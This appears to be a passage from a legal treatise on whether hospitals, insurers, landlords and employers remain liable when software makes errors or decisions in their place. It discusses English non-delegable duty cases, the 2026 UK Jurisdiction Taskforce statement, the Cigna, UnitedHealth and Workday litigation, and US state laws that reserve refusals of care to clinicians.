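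## Whether a software error breaches a non-delegable duty of care

Suppose a hospital tells a patient that her scan is clear when it shows a tumour. If a freelance radiologist wrote the report and any competent colleague would have seen the tumour, the hospital is liable, because it had a duty to ensure that whoever read the scan took reasonable care. That test is hard to apply if a program wrote the report. English law does not treat software as a person, so software owes no duty and cannot be negligent. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has breached a duty to the patient, even though she has suffered the same harm.

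On the reasoning in *AA*, negligence is not a state of mind, so a judge could compare a program's report with the one a careful radiologist would have written, even though the program has no mind. A greater obstacle is that breach of a non-delegable duty has so far depended on some person's carelessness, so the judge would need a reason to make that comparison. Much depends on whether the judge regards the software as a tool, a delegate or a product.

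### Tool, delegate or product

Hospitals will prefer to call the program a tool, because English common law is lenient towards people who buy tools with hidden faults. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills Ltd* (1959), a maintenance fitter was hammering a drift, a metal bar for knocking out machine parts, when a splinter flew off it into his eye. Careless heat treatment by the manufacturer had made the steel too hard. The mill had bought the drift seven years earlier from a reputable supplier and could not have found the fault by reasonable inspection, according to the trade magazine Commercial Motor.

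Davie's lawyers argued that the mill had a non-delegable duty to provide safe equipment and was therefore liable for the manufacturer's carelessness. The House of Lords disagreed. Viscount Simonds accepted that an employer cannot escape its duty by getting an expert to perform it, but thought it a misuse of language to say that the mill had delegated anything to the maker of a tool it bought on the market. *Employer's Liability for Defective Equipment*, a 1960 note in the *Sydney Law Review*, presented the decision as a firm refusal to move towards holding employers liable without fault.

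Scottish judges had taken the opposite view. They held employers liable for a supplier's hidden defect, however hard it was to discover, and left them to claim against the supplier, as Commercial Motor's *When English and Scots Disagree* explained. Parliament later adopted much the same position for employees. Under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, if an employer provides equipment with a defect that is somebody else's fault, the law also attributes the resulting injury to the employer's negligence. In *Knowles v Liverpool City Council* (1993), the House of Lords read "equipment" widely enough to include a flagstone that a labourer was laying in a pavement. It is uncertain whether the word also covers a program with no physical form. The Act protects only employees, so *Davie* still applies to a patient injured by a hospital's faulty equipment.

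The patient will therefore prefer to call the software, or the firm behind it, a delegate, so that *Woodland* applies. This is easiest when a hospital sends mammograms to an outside company that reads them with AI, a situation Locke describes in *New world order*, a solicitor's article on medical claims. The company is a legal person that has taken over the reading, much as the swimming teachers took over the lesson. It is harder if the hospital buys a licence and runs the program itself, because the developer then looks like the maker of the drift. The patient can reply that the fitter used the drift to do his own job, whereas only the program reads her scan.

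That reply works only when the facts support it. A program is close to a tool when it marks a shadow for a radiologist to examine, but close to a contractor when it sends out "normal" reports that no one has read. A hospital might use the same program in both ways.

If the software counts as a product, product liability law lets a person injured by a defect in it claim against its maker without proving carelessness. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover software supplied on its own, although it may cover a scanner with AI built in, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to the government, is reviewing the point.

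The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, from 2024, expressly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. Older programs stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers dispute whether that one covers software.

Even under the new directive, a missed tumour does not prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can reasonably expect, and nobody can reasonably expect a program to find every tumour. The directive also does not normally make a hospital liable merely for using a product, but national law may. In *Centre hospitalier universitaire de Besançon v Dutrueux* (2011), a faulty heated mattress had burned a boy during surgery, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not stop France from making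 the public hospital liable without fault.

### The Legal Statement of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a Legal Statement on non-deliberate harm from AI under English private law. It does not bind any court, but few AI cases have reached the courts and judges are likely to consult it. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out that the Taskforce added its discussion of non-delegable duties after the consultation draft.

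The Taskforce rules out vicarious liability for AI because software cannot commit a tort. A hospital can still be vicariously liable for a doctor who uses AI carelessly. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of a non-delegable duty. An NHS trust, the public body that runs a group of hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it in patient care. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault. The Taskforce reasons that diagnosis is part of the care the trust has taken on.

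This is probably the right result, but the reason given explains only why the duty to diagnose stays with the trust, not why the trust counts as having delegated diagnosis to the developer instead of just buying equipment from it. Providing safe tools was also an integral part of the mill's duty to Davie, and he lost. A judge who wanted to follow the Taskforce would have to distinguish *Davie*, most plausibly because the program does the diagnosing itself.

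Law firms also differ on how far the trust's liability extends. Mandagere's account concerns a defect that is the developer's fault. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that a trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. That is consistent with *Woodland*, in which Essex had to answer for its contractors however carefully it had chosen them. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) goes further, saying that someone with a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable where AI has caused the harm they were bound to prevent, even if they were not negligent in allowing its use. Read literally, this would cover errors that nobody's carelessness caused. The trust would then be guaranteeing a correct diagnosis, and English judges have refused to turn these duties into guarantees since *Hughes v Percival* in 1883, so it is safer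 to read the liability as limited to errors caused by someone's carelessness.

A trust that has paid a patient can try to recover some or all of the money from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The trust must show that the developer was itself liable to the patient. The Taskforce thinks that the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce also considers a developer more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. The manufacturer of the drift, by contrast, never saw it again. But if a reasonable programmer would have found the software failure difficult to predict, a negligence claim against the developer may fail.

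*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) notes that the terms of the contract with the developer may also limit or prevent a claim for contribution. Clyde & Co advises hospitals to insist on robust indemnities, which are promises by the developer to cover such losses. A trust that signed the developer's standard terms could bear the whole cost of the developer's mistake.

### The outside laboratory in Farraj

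The trust example depends on the words "in patient care", as an earlier case shows. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), a Jordanian couple both carried the gene for beta thalassaemia major, a serious inherited blood disorder. When Mrs Farraj was pregnant, her doctor in Amman sent a tissue sample to King's, a London hospital, for a DNA test. The couple intended to end the pregnancy if the baby had the disease. The sample was too small, so King's sent it to an independent laboratory to grow more cells. A technician there doubted whether the sample contained any tissue from the foetus, but the laboratory did not tell King's. King's tested the returned cells, which were probably the mother's, and reported that the baby did not have the disease. Mrs Farraj gave birth to a son who did.

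The trial judge ordered King's to pay a third of the damages and the laboratory two thirds. The Court of Appeal held that King's had not been careless and that the laboratory alone was responsible. Lord Justice Dyson was willing to assume that hospitals generally have a non-delegable duty to their patients, but Mrs Farraj was a patient in Amman, and King's was doing work that any specialist laboratory could have done. He compared King's with a property developer who sends concrete to a reputable specialist for testing. If the specialist is careless and the building falls down, the developer has not broken a non-delegable duty. He added that the duty would cover tests on a patient whom the hospital had admitted, because the tests would be part of her treatment.

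If King's had used a program to pick out the foetal cells, the Farrajs should still have lost against King's, because they still would not have been its patients. The same goes for a hospital that uses AI to read scans for a clinic abroad. A healthy woman who attends for a routine mammogram is in an intermediate position, because she has not been admitted for treatment but has come in person to a hospital that has agreed to examine her. Locke considers the case for a non-delegable duty to her well founded. *Hughes v Rattan* (2022) supports that view. The Court of Appeal held there that the owner of a dental practice had a non-delegable duty for treatment by self-employed dentists, although most dental patients, like her, are not especially helpless.

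An objection in *Farraj* also applies to holding hospitals liable for software. Lord Justice Dyson quoted Glanville Williams, who argued that people who hire experts should be able to rely on them, since otherwise they would need more experts to check the first ones, and so on endlessly. A hospital can hardly inspect the inside of a trained model. But this shows only that a hospital is not careless when it relies on a well-tested program. Someone with a non-delegable duty can be liable for failures they could not have spotted, and Essex owed such a duty even though it was no better at judging lifeguards than a hospital is at judging code.

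### Judging software by a human standard

On the narrower reading of the Legal Statement, a patient has no claim if neither the hospital nor the developer was careless, even if the program makes an error that any competent radiologist would have avoided. Some lawyers would fill this gap by holding the software to the standard of the person it replaces.

Locke proposes the most practical version. English law judges professionals by the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Locke argues that a trust must have scans read to that standard "no matter to whom, or to what" it delegates the reading. A judge would ask whether a competent radiologist might have written the report, regardless of how it was produced. Locke acknowledged that no judge seemed to have considered the point.

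Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, defend a similar principle in American law, that people should not get a reduced duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. But they do not apply it to every output. When a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, for example, they ask whether its designers were negligent, as with a defective product. They do not compare the model with a careless journalist, because models do not research a topic and check sources as journalists should. Their human standard therefore applies mostly to the people who build and use a system. Under this approach, a hospital could owe nothing for an error that careful people had failed to prevent.

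Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner go further in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*. They would make the user of an autonomous software agent vicariously liable for the agent's own wrongful decisions. In England this would require a change in the law, since the Taskforce rules out this kind of liability.

The human standard makes a claim much easier to prove. Under Locke's approach, a patient needs only a radiologist to look at the scan. To show instead that the developer was careless, she has to find out how it trained and tested a system that even its programmers may not fully understand. The Taskforce suggests ways to help her, such as treating her evidence generously if the developer failed to keep proper records, or letting experts rerun the program with different inputs.

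The standard works best for jobs that people used to do, and the human performance it uses for comparison will change. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce thinks that professionals may sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI. Mills & Reeve gives the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use a highly effective tumour-detection system available at reasonable cost. Once all competent radiologists use such systems, "the human standard" will mean the standard of a human with good software, which may be harder for a program working alone to meet.

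Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, looks at the organisation's conduct instead of the output. Mayrhofer's version of enterprise liability requires fault, although the term sounds like liability without fault and Beckers and Teubner use it for a regime of their own. It starts from German law, which makes a business liable for harm done by its assistants only if the business itself was at fault. The law presumes this fault unless the business proves otherwise. A hospital must choose, instruct and supervise both its staff and its software, organise how they work together, and take every precaution that is possible and reasonable.

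For example, a hospital might have to make doctors record their own opinion before they see the software's, because there is some evidence that doctors are then better at ignoring wrong advice. Mayrhofer is also concerned with doctors who wrongly reject good advice. Such a standard demands more than buying a reputable product, but a hospital that has organised everything well is not liable for the errors that remain. The European Commission proposed a directive on fault-based claims about AI in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025, which leaves the details to national courts.

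### Six missed cancers

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A hospital uses a program to report on scans without a radiologist. Over a year, 100 patients have cancers visible on their scans, and the program misses six. Three of the misses happen because the developer carelessly left one type of scanner out of testing. A competent radiologist would have seen four of the six tumours. The hospital chose, tested and monitored the program with care. All six patients can prove that the delayed diagnosis harmed them.

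| Rule | What the patient must prove about the error | Patients the hospital must compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The hospital was careless | 0 |
| Attribution of the developer's fault | The developer was careless | 3 |
| Human standard | A competent radiologist would have seen the tumour | 4 |
| Strict liability for wrong results | The program missed the tumour | 6 |

*Davie* leads to 0. Mayrhofer's proposal also leads to 0, because this hospital organised everything properly. The trust example leads to 3 on its narrower reading, and Mishcon de Reya's wording, taken literally, leads to 6.

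The three patients harmed by the developer's carelessness may not all be among the four whom a radiologist would have diagnosed. Since there are only six patients, between one and three must be in both groups. If a court treated either ground as sufficient, the hospital would have to compensate between four and six people. Under the human standard alone, it could seek a contribution from the developer only for patients in both groups. Unless its contract gave it more, it would bear the full cost of between one and three of the four claims.

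A good objection to the human standard is that it could discourage a hospital from buying a safer system. Suppose that competent radiologists would have missed 11 of the 100 cancers, including 9 that the program finds. The program misses 6, including 4 that the radiologists would have found. When radiologists read the scans, the hospital paid nothing, because competent doctors can miss a tumour without negligence. After switching to the program, it has to compensate the four patients whose cancers radiologists would have found, even though fewer cancers are missed overall. Its liability for these new errors is not reduced by the nine extra cancers the program finds.

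That should worry anyone who wants hospitals to adopt better technology. But the four patients would have been diagnosed under the old arrangement, and it is not obvious why they should bear the loss from an improvement that helped other people. The hospital saves on radiologists' time and can spread the loss through insurance or a lower price from the developer. For scans, the human standard seems fairer than attributing the developer's fault to the hospital, although attribution has firmer support in the English cases.

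### Financial loss and indignity

The patients in these examples all suffered physical harm. The harm from most automated decisions about benefits, credit and immigration is instead the loss of an income, a loan or the right to work, or the humiliation of not being heard. English law rarely imposes a duty of care to prevent purely financial loss unless the defendant has assumed responsibility for it, and negligence claims for distress or indignity alone do not normally succeed. If the defendant owes no duty of care, it has no non-delegable duty that a software error could breach.

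The courts have rejected claims of this sort against human decision-makers. In *Rowley v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that the Child Support Agency owed no duty of care to a mother and her children when it assessed and collected their maintenance, partly because the legislation provided its own remedies. It reached a similar conclusion in *Home Office v Mohammed* (2011), where the claimants blamed maladministration for years of delay over their immigration status. In *Smeaton v Equifax* (2013), a man could not recover damages in negligence from a credit reference agency that kept a bankruptcy order on his file after a court had rescinded it.

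There are exceptions. In *Durkin v DSG Retail* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank should have taken reasonable care before telling credit agencies that a customer had defaulted. The New York lawyers in *Kleeman* were responsible for their process server even though their client's loss was financial. But they had agreed to act for her, and a benefits office or visa section has usually made no such agreement with the people whose cases it decides.

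Negligence law can compensate for physical injuries like Ms Pike's broken hip, although the council's statutory role makes her claim uncertain. If she had avoided the fall by paying a private carer for the missing twelve hours a week, she would have lost only money and would almost certainly have no claim in negligence, however careless the council or the developer had been.

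## Insurers, landlords and employers that let software decide

People who lose money or an opportunity through somebody else's bad decision have more legal claims in the United States. Negligence is of limited use there too, but insurers owe policyholders a duty of good faith, and federal statutes forbid landlords and employers from discriminating. Neither kind of claim requires a physical injury. Under most of these rules, a company may let software decide but is responsible for the result. In health insurance, however, some policies and a growing number of state laws require a clinician to decide.

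### The insurer's duty of good faith

American courts hold that an insurance policy includes an implied promise by the insurer to treat the policyholder fairly and in good faith. In many states, an insurer that breaks this promise commits a tort as well as a breach of contract. The policyholder can then seek compensation for distress and punitive damages, whereas contract damages are usually limited to the unpaid benefit. In *Gruenberg v. Aetna* (1973), the owner of a Los Angeles restaurant that had burned down alleged that his insurers had encouraged a false suspicion of arson to avoid paying him. California's Supreme Court let him sue them in tort.

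The reasons resemble those for a school's duty in *Woodland*. A policyholder has paid in advance, claims at a bad moment, and cannot buy another policy for a building that has already burned. She also has no say in who handles the claim, and insurers often pay outside firms to do it.

Several states have therefore made the duty non-delegable. In *Scott Wetzel Services, Inc. v. Johnson* (1991), Chief Justice Rovira accepted that a Colorado employer that insured itself against workplace injuries could not pass the duty to the claims service it had hired, but he dissented from the majority's decision to make the claims service liable as well. Most states agree with the dissent. The Vermont Superior Court, discussing the 2019 Iowa case *De Dios v. Indemnity Insurance*, listed the usual reasons: a duty to the policyholder would conflict with the adjuster's duty to the insurer, and it would usually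 be redundant because the insurer is already liable. Colorado still makes an outside firm liable if it performs an insurer's functions and has a financial incentive to limit claims, according to *Colorado Lawyer*'s "Insurance Adjuster Liability in Bad Faith Claims." A software developer that charged a flat fee would probably not be liable under that test, but one that took a share of the savings might be.

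This duty covers software more easily than the English duty of care does, because the policyholder complains about how the insurer handled her claim and does not need to find a careless programmer. Insurers faced the same issue with Colossus, a program from the 1990s that used fixed rules to value injury claims and that they described as advisory. The trial lawyer Rick Wagner recounts in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) that lawsuits and investigations showed it often anchored what adjusters offered, and that state regulators settled with the insurer Allstate over its use. Wagner argues that courts and regulators treated the program as part of the insurer's own conduct. He represents injured people, and his article concerns negligence more than bad faith, but his argument applies to bad faith too.

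Many states require proof that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing a claim, or recklessly ignored that possibility. If no employee opened the file, nobody at the insurer had that knowledge. A court could still reasonably find that the insurer was reckless in letting a program refuse claims that no employee had read, although an insurer that had tested the program well would have a decent defense.

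A larger obstacle is that federal law displaces the bad-faith tort for many of the people most likely to need it. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) generally does this for health plans that private employers provide, and the Medicare Act does it for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover older people in place of the government's own scheme. The two best-known lawsuits over automated refusals of health care arose under these statutes, so the patients have had to rely on other legal arguments.

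### The promise that a doctor would decide

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* concerns PxDx, a system that checks medical bills against preset criteria. The complaint alleges that Cigna's doctors then refuse the bills that don't match in batches, without opening the patients' files. It also alleges that they refused more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which would come to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Those figures come from documents that the news organisation ProPublica reported, and Cigna has called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

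Cigna's plans stated that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that even if the plans gave Cigna discretion to interpret them, it could not read them as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This ruling interprets the plans. Because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the complaint is true, Drozd did not find that the doctors had only pushed a button or that they had taken 1.2 seconds.

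He did make one factual finding, in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer swore that the company sends a separate letter whenever it refuses a claim through PxDx, and that three of the six plaintiffs had received none. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. The case is named after one of the three, Suzanne Kisting-Leung.

Drozd's division of the claims matches the distinction between retained responsibility and personal performance. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, with permission to try again, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. But he allowed the claim about who had made the decision. People who could not yet show that Cigna owed them anything could still object that the wrong decider had refused them and ask for an injunction to make Cigna change its process.

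In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the parties to the case reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to represent a class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns a similar promise. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of doctors' judgement and threatened to dismiss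 employees who departed from it. Potter also reports that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the program, set a target in internal documents of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length.

The "90 per cent error rate" attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint and is the share of appeals that patients won. Only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and they probably had the best cases, so the figure cannot be an error rate for all refusals. It does suggest that many people with good grounds never appealed.

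UnitedHealth's policy documents told customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed the bad-faith claims because deciding them would require judging whether the refusals were reasonable, which Medicare's rules already govern. He let the contract claims continue because a court could decide them by asking only whether UnitedHealth had done what its documents promised. UnitedHealth objected in a *Letter from Defendants* (2025) that the promise merely tracked a Medicare regulation, so federal law should displace the contract claims too. The argument is plausible, but Tunheim declined to reconsider.

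No court has yet found that nH Predict decided a claim. According to Tunheim, UnitedHealth at first denied using the program at all. More recently, it has denied using it to make coverage decisions. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge left that dispute for later but ordered the company to hand over documents on whether it designed the program to replace doctors. The company did not have to disclose the source code. The order also cites a Senate staff report that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is suggestive, but it does not show whether the program or a stricter policy was responsible.

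The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) offers one measure of what a patient loses when a program wrongly takes a doctor's place but reaches the right answer, namely the extra premium that customers paid for a service they did not receive. UnitedHealth wants to argue in response that courts may not second-guess premiums filed with a regulator. In the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and told both sides to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

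### State laws that reserve refusals to clinicians

A statute is harder for an insurer to escape than a promise in its policy, which it can rewrite. Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional to "deny or modify" a request for care for reasons of medical necessity. Drozd held that the alleged use of PxDx would violate this section. He also held that ERISA did not displace it, because the section regulates insurance by barring Californians from accepting decisions by "anyone or anything" other than a licensed professional in exchange for a lower premium.

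SB 1120, in force since January 2025, expressly applies the rule to software. An insurer may use AI to help review requests if the tool uses the patient's own clinical history and does not rely solely on group data. But the tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must determine medical necessity after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

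Other states have since reserved slightly different acts:

| Law | In force from | What it reserves or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity; a clinician must determine necessity |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly" |
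| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care for lack of medical necessity |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must individually review each refusal for lack of medical necessity and use independent medical judgement |

Each state requires a human only for refusals. Software can usually still gather the records, compare a request with the guidelines and draft a recommendation, and it can probably also approve treatment by itself. One sentence of SB 1120, read alone, would require a clinician for every finding on medical necessity, but it refers back to section 1367.01(e), which covers only denials and modifications. California's law also does not cover refusals on grounds other than medical necessity, such as an expired policy or a faulty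 billing code. Software could therefore lawfully have issued Cigna's refusal to one of the *Kisting-Leung* plaintiffs, which Cigna attributed to a "missing or invalid" code.

The wording matters when a doctor agrees with the software after a glance. Under Nebraska's law, the insurer could argue that the doctor's agreement was a second basis for the refusal, although a patient could reply that it added nothing. Arizona's law addresses this problem better because it forbids the medical director to rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Proving that the director did so would still be hard without records of how long each review took.

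None of these laws protects everyone in its state. ERISA stops states from regulating the health plans of employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance, and these plans cover most Americans who get health coverage through work. After Tunheim's ruling, state rules on how insurers decide claims are also unlikely to help Medicare Advantage patients.

### Landlords and tenant-screening companies

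Housing law does not require a human to make the decision. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids landlords from refusing someone a home because of race, sex, disability and certain other characteristics, and several federal appeal courts have called this duty non-delegable. In *Alexander v. Riga* (2000), Maria Riga told a Black couple that a flat in Pittsburgh was not available, although it was. She managed the property, which she owned with her husband, Joseph. The appeal court held Joseph responsible too, even though he had not dealt with the couple.

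*Walker v. Crigler* (1992) explains the reason more fully. A property manager in Virginia had discriminated against a woman looking for a home, and the owner was liable even though he had not wanted that to happen. The court reasoned that an owner who takes the rent should not be able to avoid the Act by leaving someone else to prevent discrimination. This argument is narrower and better than one based on the importance of the duty, because it depends on who profits from the letting and who can replace the manager.

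The US Supreme Court made the law less certain in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003). A salesman at a Californian estate agency had allegedly prevented a mixed-race couple from buying a house, and they sued both the company and David Meyer, who owned and ran it. The court held unanimously that the Act imposes ordinary vicarious liability, so the company was liable for its salesman's acts, but Meyer was not liable merely because he owned or controlled the company. The justices saw no sign that Congress meant to impose a special non-delegable duty on corporate officers. They did not decide whether property owners have one, so *Alexander* still stands, though with less support.

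The gap matters when a landlord buys a score from a screening company, which is not its employee and may not be its agent. A tenant can often avoid the problem because the landlord itself refuses the tenancy. In 2015 the Supreme Court also held that the Act allows claims of *disparate impact*, which challenge a practice that burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. These claims do not require intent to discriminate, so a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that a program has no mind.

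Tenants have also tried to hold screening companies liable. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that would have paid most of her rent. A management company turned her down after SafeRent gave her a low score. The management company told her that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She and another applicant alleged that the score relied on credit history and ignored vouchers, which disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge allowed the Fair Housing Act claim to continue because the Act does not limit liability to landlords. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless outside experts had validated the score.

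CoreLogic, another screening company, fared better at trial. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son to move into her flat in Connecticut. CoreLogic's software reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record, and the building's managers refused him. The record was a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. In 2019 a judge ruled that CoreLogic could be liable if it had effectively made the decision. The trial judge found in 2023 that it had not, because the managers had chosen which kinds of record the software should flag and had made the final decision themselves.

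The two cases can be reconciled, because SafeRent's customers could not change how it calculated a score, whereas CoreLogic's customer set the filter. If that difference is decisive, a vendor becomes responsible when its own criteria exclude applicants. This rule is tentative, since one case settled and the other depended on a single landlord's settings. In both cases, the landlord's own duty was unaffected.

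### Workday as the employer's agent

Employers cannot avoid their duty by outsourcing either. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), Arizona let its employees choose a pension from several private companies, all of which paid women less per month than men. The Supreme Court held the state responsible for the discrimination, as the employer, even though outside companies had set the terms. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, similarly bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

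*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the software company is liable as well. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

Mobley's argument depends on the federal employment discrimination statutes, which apply to employers and define an employer to include its "agent". He argues that Workday is an agent because employers delegated to it a job they traditionally did themselves, sorting through applicants and rejecting some. Judge Rita Lin accepted in July 2024 that this could be right if Mobley proved his facts. She wrote that treating software differently from a person reading CVs "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern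 era". On this reasoning, the developer of a spreadsheet would not be an agent, since the employer does the sorting, but the developer of a program that recommends some applicants and rejects others might be. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to bring their age claims together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Claims under California's employment discrimination law may also proceed (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). Workday is based in California but had argued that the state's law did not apply, a position Lin called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang,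 Judge Says*). The California claims could prove stronger, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) that a business acting as an employer's agent can itself be liable under that law.

In its latest filings, from 10 November 2026, Workday asks Lin to break up the group of older applicants and to refuse permission for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions". Workday also argues that two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. CoreLogic won with this defence, and it could succeed again where customers set their own criteria. According to Mills, the hearing on the older applicants' group is on 9 March 2027. Lin has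 not decided whether Workday was in fact anyone's agent, or whether its software discriminated.

If Mobley wins, the employers will be no less liable than before, because an agent's liability under these statutes adds to the employer's. A company that used Workday to reject him could not use that as a defense. Most states refuse to add a second defendant in bad-faith insurance cases because the insurer is already there to pay. But a policyholder has one claim, against an insurer she knows. Without Workday as a defendant, Mobley would have had to sue a hundred employers separately over what he says was the same software.

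### Why only health insurers need a human

The duties of good faith, fair housing and equal employment hold a company responsible for its decisions but let it automate them. If a landlord's software treated every applicant lawfully, nobody could complain under the Fair Housing Act that no person had read the application. SB 1120 and similar laws, like the promises in Cigna's and UnitedHealth's documents, require a person to make certain decisions, so a company that left those decisions to software would break them even if the software never made a mistake. These requirements mostly cover refusals, which makes sense because patients don't need protection from automated approvals.

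Legislators have gone further for health care than for housing or jobs, partly because medicine has a licensed profession to which a statute can reserve a decision, and a finding of medical necessity is recognisably a medical judgement. Letting flats has no equivalent. The anti-discrimination statutes also exist because people discriminated when they were free to choose, and a law that reserved tenancy decisions to human judgement would return those decisions to landlords like Maria Riga.

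But making a duty non-delegable helps only the people whom that duty protects. An applicant whom software rejects for a silly reason unconnected with race, age, sex or disability usually has no claim against the employer or the vendor. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute mistakes in background reports, such as one about a dropped shoplifting charge, but it would not help someone with an accurate record who was rejected because of a badly designed score.

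## When the official named in a statute must decide personally

The American state laws that reserve refusals of care to clinicians cover one kind of decision. English public law has a much wider presumption that when Parliament gives a power to a particular person or body, it intends them to use it themselves. An Act can displace the presumption expressly or by implication, and judges have accepted so many exceptions that ministers and councillors make few routine decisions in person. Those exceptions developed in cases about human officials, and it is unsettled whether any of them covers software.

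### The dockers in Barnard

*Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953) shows how strictly judges can apply the presumption. A statutory scheme controlled who could work in Britain's docks. The national board that ran it had delegated its disciplinary powers to local boards, as the scheme allowed. Each local board had equal numbers of employers' and workers' representatives. Some London dockers refused to unload raw sugar the way their employers wanted, and received notices suspending them without pay. An appeal tribunal upheld the suspensions.

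The men sued. Documents disclosed during the case showed that the London board had never considered the matter, because it had left suspensions to its port manager. The Court of Appeal held that the board had no power to delegate them. Lord Justice Denning said that a body can often delegate an administrative function but can rarely delegate a judicial one, and that suspending a man from his livelihood was closer to judging than to administration. The suspensions were void from the start, so neither the board's later approval nor the tribunal's decision could make them valid. The dockers won declarations that the suspensions were unlawful, without having to prove they had been right about the sugar.

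Judges now rely less on the word "judicial". In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957), another docker's case, Lord Somervell looked at the nature of the duty and the character of the body that held it. This approach explains *Barnard* better, because the local board's balanced membership protected the dockers and a port manager acting alone did not.

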